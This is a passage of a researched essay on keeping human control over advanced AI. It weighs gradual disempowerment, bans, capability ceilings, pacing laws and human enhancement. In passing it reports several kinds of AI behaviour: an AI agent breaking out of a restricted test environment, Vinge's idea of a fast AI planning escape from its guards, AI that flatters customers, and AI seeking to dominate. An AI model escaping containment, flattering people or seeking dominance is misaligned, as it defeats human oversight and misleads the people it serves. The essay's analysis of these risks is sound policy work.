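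Duvenaud calls good advice from AI the biggest reason for hope, but doubts it will be enough. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. They may also lack access to the best advice. Governments will want AI to refuse to help terrorists, and may then make it refuse to help organise an effective protest. Officials would then have AI that does whatever they say, while everyone else would have a restricted version.

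Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells hard truths and eventually stop using it themselves. Rival states cannot check that each other's AI will keep an agreement, because neither will let a foreign system inspect its training data and code. Davidson still thought this unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

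Kulveit answered in the comments by asking whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, the people nominally in charge will end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country has turned from a republic into a dictatorship, which citizens and officials would resist. Davidson asked why leaders would not see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's argument needs a better answer to this, since a president with an honest AI adviser has good reason to ask it about that risk and change its instructions in response.

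But Davidson's objection applies mainly to the people at the top. If a few dozen people direct a country's AI and nobody else can influence them, most of its citizens have lost control of their institutions. Davidson agrees that competition could cause this without anyone setting out to seize power. Whether the few dozen would also lose control makes little difference to those citizens.

Davidson also argues that people can deal with these problems as they appear. A coup may succeed before anyone can respond, but a gradual loss of control gives people time to study it, and they will have much better AI to help them. He would therefore leave most of the work until later.

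It is unclear how much time they would have, because "gradual" only rules out a sudden takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI may compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper also argues that some measures work only if taken in advance. For example, an agreement to share power after very capable AI arrives is much easier to reach before anyone has that power.

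People may also find it hard to notice that they are losing control. Politicians who rely on AI advisers may serve their voters better for years, and only later find that nobody in government can judge the advice. Duvenaud compares such people to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as evidence that the farmer is on its side. Some of the paper's authors are working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index to make the loss measurable, but even a measure like the share of income that goes to humans may become misleading if people and machines start to disagree about who counts as human. Davidson is right that a slow problem leaves more time for correction than a coup, but people would need to know what to measure before they could use that time.

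### Who would own the machines?

People could keep their wealth even if they lost their wages. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all the income they produce goes to their owners, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could easily make more of them, which might push those wages down to little more than the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest. Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that everyone would have an income that did not depend on yearly handouts.

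Kulveit replied that it is hard to invest in a whole economy when it is changing so fast. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good financial advice. Duvenaud compares these people to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Property rights and taxes also depend on a state to enforce them, so people who live on dividends still rely on a government that no longer needs their work.

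People can also own something on paper and have very little say over it. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its forerunners collected customs for kings who could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave way after seeing what had happened to others. This history looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by surrender elsewhere than like a gradual loss of power. The objection weakens the example as evidence that power can be lost unnoticed, but not the point that someone can remain the owner in name after losing the power to decide.

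Davidson's defence of ownership shows the same problem. He says people could compete by letting their AI make as much money as possible without oversight. An owner who did this might become very rich, but would no longer decide what the business does. Economic models can estimate how much income people might keep through ownership, but control also depends on whether they can still change how their property is used.

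The case against disempowerment is stronger if people refuse to give AI rights, especially the right to own property, until they are sure it is aligned. Davidson sees no competitive pressure to give up this safeguard, because a company can make just as much money for a human owner as for an AI one. This seems right for companies, which also have a good reason not to let their products demand freedom, since that would ruin their business.

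But AI could gain power without rights if people with legal authority signed whatever it proposed. Pressure to grant AI rights might also come from outside the companies. Duvenaud expects that people with poor prospects will be tempted to side with AI, and doubts that the most productive and persuasive beings in a society would lack legal standing forever. He acknowledges that this is speculation about a distant future. A society that kept human owners well informed could resist this pressure for a long time.

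### Were institutions ever on people's side?

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts by claiming that societies are fairly well aligned with human interests, but critics can point to a good deal of evidence against this. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. If people never had much control, AI may be taking away less of it than the paper suggests.

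Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI threatens whatever alignment present institutions have, without claiming that those institutions are just or satisfy everyone. Duvenaud goes further and agrees with the critics that people have very little control over their governments, even in the West. He thinks this has been tolerable because every government, good or bad, needed people to keep the country running.

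This reply relies even more on the powerful needing people, which has often been poor protection. Slaveholders needed their slaves, and medieval lords needed their serfs. Duvenaud says that even the worst governments killed only a small fraction of their people, but the Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth or more of Cambodia's population in under four years. Needing people seems to restrain rulers mainly when those people can organise, move elsewhere or refuse to work. Trade unions, courts and elections made these actions safer and more effective, so the deliberate controls matter more than Duvenaud allows.

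Weak institutions also make the problem harder to correct. Voters who already struggle to change a policy that most of them dislike are unlikely to find it easier once the companies that favor it pay most of the taxes. Countries whose citizens can still get unpopular policies reversed would have a better chance of keeping control, provided those citizens acted before their governments stopped needing them.

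## The case that control requires stopping or capping AI

Some writers think people can keep control of advanced AI only by stopping or limiting its progress. Their proposals range from banning more capable systems for decades to making a company wait a few weeks before it uses a new model to help build the next one.

The case for stopping predates advanced AI. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He feared intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology more than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large state programme, but these technologies might copy themselves, and a small group with the right knowledge could use them. Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop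 pursuing some kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States, which gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Generals also had little use for germs that might infect their own side, whereas nearly everyone has a use for better AI. But the most capable AI has turned out to be easier to detect than Joy feared, because it needs huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a laboratory in a garage. The strictest proposals today depend on this.

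### A ban lasting decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to ban the development of more capable AI worldwide. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that an international authority monitor all large collections of AI chips, suggesting a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods, and they want states to be ready to destroy a data centre whose operators break the rules.

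Yudkowsky and Soares think the first superintelligence has to work on the first try, because a failure could leave nobody able to make a second attempt. Bridge builders, by contrast, became good at their work partly by studying bridges that fell down. They think today's scientists depend too much on this kind of trial and error to succeed on the first try, even with somewhat more care.

They neither want a permanent ban nor think one is possible. They want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the book's website, begins with "No". It predicts that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to create AI, or that some rogue group would get round the ban. The plan is to use the decades gained by a ban to raise human intelligence through biotechnology, until researchers are able enough to build superintelligence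 safely. This meets neither condition in the question, since it halts AI progress and then enhances people.

### Tools in place of agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, favours a narrower ban. Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes ways to stop anyone from building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these would still be allowed. For example, a program may predict the shapes of proteins better than any biologist, but it does nothing else and acts only when somebody runs it. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive.

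Aguirre worries about generality because it makes a system hard to predict. *Keep the Future Human* likens narrow AI to ordinary software, whose makers know its range of behaviour. OpenAI trained GPT-4 only to generate text accurately, yet the model picked up many unplanned abilities. Its training text came from many kinds of work, and it had to learn something of the work itself to predict that text well.

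Governments would enforce the limits, as they do with nuclear technology. They would track how much computing power companies use, cap the amount used for any one system, and apply stricter safety rules to systems that have more of the three properties. Anyone who built a system with all three would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Aguirre gives no date for lifting the limits. He accepts that developers could in principle build general systems with guaranteed bounds on their behaviour, though nobody builds AI that way now.

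Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to keep out. A few lines of code can feed a chatbot's answers back to it as new instructions and let it act on them, so a customer can turn a general tool into an agent after the regulator has approved it. Liability helps by giving the seller a reason to prevent this and the customer a reason not to try it.

People can also lose control gradually when AI systems are only tools. The loan systems in the earlier example were narrow, and each bank could switch off its own, but the country still could not go back to human judgment. Aguirre's limits would slow this kind of loss, since a company that can only buy tools still needs people to use them, but they would not prevent it in any field where the tool makes the decision and a person only signs off on it.

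### An agreement to wait until 2040

The most detailed plan for a delay is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the governments of the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by negotiating and enforcing severe limits on AI progress and robot production. The group recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, the delay ends with superintelligence, to which people eventually transfer authority.

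In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that the group doubts a short delay would help much. Its members do not expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI doing much of the research. They want many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland recommends that companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and that if China refuses any deal, development resume as slowly as it can without China getting ahead.

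*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability arrives in a given jurisdiction. One country can do this by itself, without first negotiating a treaty. In the *AI 2040* scenario, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but a month after publishing the scenario, the group suggested that starting with domestic regulation might work better in reality.

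Some readers found the scenario's politics too optimistic. One praised its detail in a comment on the announcement, but objected that it seems to assume America's leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. Those leaders would have to believe that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy and China policy are the same subject. The reader thought most politicians see the two policies as unrelated, and pointed out that China was already America's most important foreign policy problem, yet this had not shaped what America did.

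The same reader asked why the government in the scenario never takes over the AI companies. The government has the legal power to do so, the companies are unpopular, and the United States has taken more drastic measures before, such as prohibiting alcohol. A president who believed superintelligence was coming would be very unlikely to leave it to private companies, and one who didn't believe it would have no reason to make a deal with China.

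The group partly answers this by claiming only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for. There has also been a small step in the plan's direction. By the autumn of 2026, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline requires almost no sacrifice from a government, whereas the plan would require it to hold back its most valuable industry for a decade. The reader's point about nationalisation is harder to answer, since a government that owned the companies would have its own reasons to make them go faster.

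### A ceiling that rises

Until the autumn of 2026, the idea of limiting AI's intelligence came mostly from critics of AI companies. In October, Newton (2026) reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that people were discussing such a limit at The Curve, an annual Berkeley conference for laboratory executives, officials and non-profit organisations. OpenAI proposed one eight weeks later.

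OpenAI says AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future, and it gives this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company's central argument for a limit, that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." This is a notable concession because OpenAI's plans have relied heavily on alignment.

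Under the proposal, the leading laboratories would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and a laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

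OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A lower score means better prediction, which requires the model to have learned more about whatever the text describes.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that most of the methods used to build modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from training in prediction. He therefore wants companies to compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

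A limit on perplexity would cover gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would miss, because perplexity measures the result of training. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone.

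But perplexity is an odd way to compare AI with people. People are worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models, so AI passed them on this measure years ago, and no human score could show where to set a limit. The score also describes a model after its first and longest stage of training. Developers then train it further to reason and use tools, which can make it far more capable at real work. Two models with equal scores could therefore differ greatly in ability, and a laboratory that had reached the limit could keep improving its model by other means.

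The proposal's larger gap is that it sets no limit yet. Constantin points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories comply, or what would happen to those that did not. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's text "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

OpenAI can reply that it offered only a starting point, and that a number it chose alone would bind nobody else. It also says that in September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, which set it back against competitors. The pause is better evidence of intent than the proposal. But a company can end its own pause whenever it likes, and as written, the agreement OpenAI describes sets no number, so no laboratory could break it.

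### A speed limit

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants to slow AI down but not to cap it. In September, he called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, adding that "progress will still seem fast" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On the day OpenAI published its proposal, he rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

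Amodei's main concern is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people intervening in the process or understanding it. AI cannot do this yet, but it already speeds up AI development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model. For 60 to 90 days, the company could not use that model to make future models more capable, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially.

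Amodei wants legislation to include five elements: the waiting period, risk assessments by the companies, mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies with much the same access as employees, and a broader principle of pacing the most advanced AI. He would also let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then.

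How much time does a waiting period buy? Less than its length suggests, because researchers carry on with the previous model while they wait. Suppose a new model would let them work s times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of w days, they do what would have taken w/s days with the new model, so the wait sets them back by

w × (1 − 1/s) days.

If each model makes research 25% faster than the last, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days, and the waits for ten generations of models would delay it by 120 days in all.

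These figures are invented, but detailed modelling gives a similar answer. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland estimates that the recommended wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from models by the AI Futures Project, so they do not confirm each other. All of these delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei, in his first essay, hoped pacing might provide.

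In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calculates that 14-day waits would add only 84 days before AI escaped control if six generations of models remained. This generously assumes that all progress would stop during each wait. Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In this analogy, Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 km/h, but Häggström thinks the driver should stop, whatever the other drivers do.

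Lifland is more positive about the waiting period, which he considers a promising method that should last longer. He thinks Anthropic will learn something from practising it. He is less impressed by the postponed training run. His group estimates from its model that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

Amodei would judge that postponement by what Anthropic did with the time. The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both sides may be right, because a delay can set back the company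 that makes it and still do little to slow the industry.

Others doubt that Amodei should set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the first essay, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The second essay partly addresses this by calling for laws, outside testers and a federal standard that states could exceed. But until such laws exist, Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier and when to end the experiment.

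Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of these legal proposals but objects to Amodei's underlying belief that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". He says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. A delay of a few months may be worthwhile if careful engineering is nearly enough to make AI safe, but it will probably be too short if nobody yet knows how to align superintelligence.

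### What a delay would cost

Amodei illustrates the harm of delay with his father, who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would have prevented one in ten of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 60 million more deaths.

A supporter of delay can accept that figure and compare it with the deaths a delay might prevent. Sixty million people are about 0.75% of the 8 billion now alive. If the delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more lives than it loses, on average. If AI would have prevented every death during the delay, the threshold rises to 7.5 points. The comparison leaves out future generations, who would strengthen the case for delay, and AI's benefits other than longer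 life, which would weaken it. Two people can value medicine equally and still disagree about delay because they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts.

A delay need not forgo every benefit, either. Aguirre's limits would still allow narrow AI systems to search for drugs. In *AI 2040*, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, despite the limits. The average person also becomes about 200 times richer, partly because the state pays everyone a dividend. If the economy grew anything like this fast under the limits, few people would mind them. But the growth figure comes from the economic model of the group that recommends the plan, and the world economy has never grown at anything like that rate. Limits strict enough to keep AI safe might also make it much less useful than the group assumes.

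### How long a limit could hold

Limits on computing power weaken with age, because researchers keep finding ways to build equally capable AI with less of it. Suppose a law permits one M-th of the computing power that dangerous AI needs when the law is passed, and the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year. The limit then stops working after

T = ln M / ln r years.

With a thousandfold margin and a threefold fall each year, T is about six years. If a ban on research slowed the fall to 1.5-fold a year, the margin would last 17 years. This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict research as well as chips, though many scientists would find the limits on research harder to accept.

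Even safety research could shorten a ban on new AI models, if the government encouraged people to study the existing ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that researchers would partly understand how those models work long before they fully understood it. The partial understanding might be enough to build much more efficient AI, but not enough to align it.

A lower limit would last longer, but it would also bring more people under inspection. Inspectors who start with a few hundred data centres would have to move on to universities and small firms, and eventually to computers in people's homes. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", which is one reason they want a way out of the ban. That way out may come late. If making people more intelligent took 60 years instead of 30, the most intrusive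 inspections would fall in the second half of the ban. By then, governments would have spent decades building up the power to carry them out, and people would have lost some control over the state in order to keep control of AI.

A limit on what a model can do, such as OpenAI's, does not weaken as training methods become more efficient, because it applies to the model's abilities however it was trained. But inspectors can test only the models they know about. As training gets cheaper, more groups will be able to build a forbidden model without anyone noticing, so enforcing the limit would eventually require much the same surveillance as a ban.

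### Does a rising ceiling halt progress?

A cap on AI that rises with safety evidence allows progress as long as the evidence keeps coming. It would hardly slow a company that passes each test soon after building each model. If the evidence stops, the cap becomes an indefinite ban on further progress that nobody voted for. Whether OpenAI's proposal lets AI keep advancing therefore depends on how hard it turns out to be to show that a model is safe, and on who judges the evidence.

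Lifland doubts that anyone can yet judge well whether a particular model is safe, and he expects arguments over this to be unavoidable given the state of the science. He still wants governments to have the power to block a model, since he trusts companies' judgment less. To slow the industry, his group prefers caps on the computing power companies can use for AI research, because an inspector can measure computing power without determining what a model might do. But caps are cruder, and they would hold back a safe design as much as a dangerous one.

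OpenAI's reasoning also suggests that the ceiling could not rise forever if people stayed as they are. Altman gives two grounds for raising it, confidence in safety and growth in human capabilities. Without the second, only confidence in safety is left. But OpenAI also says that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding, and no amount of evidence of alignment would remove that problem. Better tools for explaining what a system is doing might let the ceiling rise much higher before it had to stop, perhaps high enough for AI to cure most diseases first. After that, the laboratories would have to hold AI where it was, accept systems that people cannot control, or find a way to make people more capable.

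## The case that control requires enhancing people

If people became more capable along with AI, they might keep control of it without limiting its progress. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, explored this idea in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He thought no government could prevent it, since a country that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He also doubted that people could confine a machine that intelligent, because if it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have almost two years to plan an escape for every minute that passed for them.

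Vinge suggested amplifying human intelligence as another route, which he thought would probably be much easier than designing a mind from nothing because evolution had already done the hardest part. Many of his proposals, such as teams of people and chess programs, were ordinary tools rather than enhancements, but he also considered direct links between brains and computers. He had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but in the end he was sure only that it might give people more options.

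### Merging with machines

Ray Kurzweil took the idea further in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted that people would merge with their machines and vastly multiply their intelligence by 2045, which would leave no separate machines to control. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that Kurzweil now advises Subsense. The company wants to send tiny particles into the brain through the nose and use a magnetic cap to read and stimulate neurons, but it is still experimenting on mice. Kurzweil thinks the smartphone slows people's access to AI.

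Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016, also focuses on speed. In the 2024 interview that Fridman published as *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he estimated that people produce less than one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per second, averaged over a day. He said that for an AI that can exchange trillions of bits per second, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". In September 2026 he said that anything that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment of people and machines, the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026).

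Sam Altman made a broader case in *The Merge* (2017), arguing that the merger had already begun because phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. He wrote that it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He called it "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected conflict between two species that both wanted to dominate the planet. Without a merger, people could become the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman assumed that AI will want to dominate, which an aligned system would not.

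Altman has since put money into the idea. He co-founded Merge Labs, which aims to connect brains to computers at much higher speeds, and his own company, OpenAI, invested in it (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). The first funding round raised about $250 million (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that he had also backed Preventive, a company that studies editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) found this hard to reconcile with his essay.

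### How much enhancement would be enough

Supporters of enhancement make three claims that require very different amounts of it. The most ambitious is that enhanced people could keep pace with AI, which requires their abilities to grow as fast as AI's for as long as AI keeps improving. The second is only that enhanced people could understand AI well enough to supervise it. They could be less capable than the AI they supervise, as long as the gap stayed small enough for supervision to work. OpenAI's ceiling, which is meant to rise as human capabilities grow, relies on this claim. The third is that enhanced researchers might solve alignment while a ban stops AI from advancing. A single large gain in ability would be enough if it came before the ban collapsed.

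### Brain interfaces

A brain interface picks up signals from neurons, and software translates them into commands or words. It could make a healthy person more capable by speeding up their exchanges with computers. Later, it might add memory or calculating power that the person could use like their own.

So far, implants have restored abilities that people had lost. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's trials, and that in November 2026 American regulators allowed the company to begin the late-stage trial that could support an application to sell its device. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that participants have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and that people who can use their hands typically control a mouse at 8 to 10 bits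 per second. In October, Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 bits per second.

A speech implant from the University of California, Davis, does better with words. Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS, used it at home for two years without researchers present (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). He produced two million words at 56 words a minute, and the implant was 99% accurate in controlled tests. Neuralink's target for normal conversation is 140 words a minute. The best implants therefore roughly match a healthy hand but are much slower than a healthy voice.

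Musk suggested in 2024 that Neuralink might reach a million bits per second within five years. Its first participant had reached 8 bits per second that spring, and the record then took almost two and a half years to rise by about 40%. To reach a million within Musk's five years, the record would now have to double every two months.

A faster connection might not help much, because the brain may be the bottleneck. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in vastly more. They predicted that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about that rate with or without electrodes. If they are right, a lawyer who could download a thousand-page contract in a second would still need days to think about it. Musk acknowledged that compressing thoughts into a few words may help people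 work out what matters.

Vinge saw part of this difficulty. He thought that a link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but that adding new pathways to an adult brain would be far harder. The connections might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming.

Healthy people may also have to wait a long time for implants. Musk would consider enhancing them once thousands of patients had used implants for years with minimal risk, which is unlikely to happen before the 2030s. Headsets that need no surgery could arrive sooner. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) expects people to talk to AI mainly by thought within a couple of years. That would let people instruct AI faster, but wouldn't necessarily help them understand what it did.

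### Embryo selection and gene editing

Couples having IVF often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA, add up the small effects of many genetic variants and estimate which child would score highest on an intelligence test. The expected gain in IQ points over an average embryo is

G = e × s × r.

Here e is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo typically exceeds the embryos' average (1.54 for ten embryos), s is the standard deviation of siblings' genetic potential (about 7.5 points), and r is the correlation between the prediction and the embryo's real potential. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points if the prediction were perfect. Real predictions are much less accurate, and Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selection would gain about 2.5 points with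 the technology of the time.

Companies already sell embryo screening for intelligence. In 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos, and that its managers claimed a gain of more than six IQ points. Any children the company helped select are still too young for anyone to check that claim.

Selection could achieve far more if laboratories could turn an embryo's cells into eggs and sperm, combine them, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five such rounds would add at most 65 IQ points. Researchers have bred mice from laboratory-made eggs, but doing the same in people would be a large step, and nobody knows how someone so far outside the normal range would turn out.

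Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA instead of choosing among embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. He had targeted one gene, but thousands of variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, so a large gain would probably take hundreds of accurate edits to the same embryo. Some enthusiasts hope to edit the brain cells of adults, without waiting a generation for edited embryos to grow up, but they would first need a safe way to get the editing tools into billions of neurons.

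The *AI 2040* plan would postpone superintelligence to 2040, when a child conceived in 2027 would be about 12. That child would start work as a researcher in the early 2050s. If companies release a much better model every six months, they will have released about 50 generations of AI by then.

Under a long ban, even a small gain in average IQ could matter because it would produce many more exceptional people. Suppose 100,000 children a year would otherwise have an average IQ of 100, and selection adds 10 points to each. The number with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 135 a year to about 980. IQ is only a rough guide to who does great research, but a sevenfold increase in people with such high scores could substantially help a small field like alignment.

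### Copying minds

Copying a mind would mean scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working model of it. The copy could think faster on faster chips, and a good researcher could quickly be copied a thousand times. Of the three routes, this one has the best chance of keeping pace with AI, since copied minds and AI would run on the same hardware.

Copying a person is also the furthest away. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. The same year, researchers at Harvard and Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the result took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how neurons behave and how their connections change as a person learns. If copying a person becomes possible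 soon, it will probably be because very capable AI did the research, and the copies would then come too late to control that AI.

### Can enhanced people keep up?

Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancement but think it has no realistic chance of keeping up with unrestrained AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they say trying would be like building a cyborg horse in 1908 to race the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but engineers would learn to build fast cars long before then. They add that screens already deliver information to the brain very well. The hard part is turning that information into skill and understanding, and scientists don't know how the brain stores either.

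Even if AI speeds up brain research, as OpenAI expects it to do at Merge Labs, it also speeds up AI research, and new models don't need years of clinical trials or time to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if scientists began to decode how the brain represents thoughts, AI developers might use the partial discovery before biologists could complete it. Enhancement research could then widen the gap between AI and people.

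Even under a ban, Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance researchers so that they have the judgment a first try at superintelligence would need. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they imagine people capable enough that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it would. They prefer biotechnology because early versions already exist and it doesn't seriously endanger the world.

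The plan needs people who are less overconfident, and today's embryo tests don't select for that. A test that predicts IQ may select people who solve puzzles faster but are just as overconfident. Enhanced researchers would also be better at building forbidden AI, so the ban would have to hold as more people became able to break it. Even so, helping to solve alignment during a ban is the most plausible of the three uses of enhancement, because AI would not be outpacing people in the meantime. Enhanced people might also be able to supervise AI if a ceiling kept it close to human level, but no enhancement yet shown in people suggests that they could keep pace with AI if it kept advancing.

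### Who would be in control after enhancement?

Even if enhancement worked, most people might lose control to those who were enhanced. Vinge warned that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". He argued that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, and that a machine designed from scratch might be kinder. The risk depends partly on how quickly everyone else can catch up. Adults who missed the first brain implants could buy later ones, but embryo selection could not enhance people who were already born.

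Wide access would reduce that danger but could make enhancement hard to refuse. If workers with implants do twice as much, an employer who hires people without them will lose business, and parents may select embryos mainly because other parents do. Someone who accepts an implant to keep a job may gain some control over AI, but has lost control over the more personal decision of whether to get one. In 2024, before joining OpenAI, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* that augmenting the brain was probably the only way people could keep up with what AI would unleash, although he thought headsets, or even just better software, might be enough. He wanted people to be able to opt out and doubted that market forces alone would let them.

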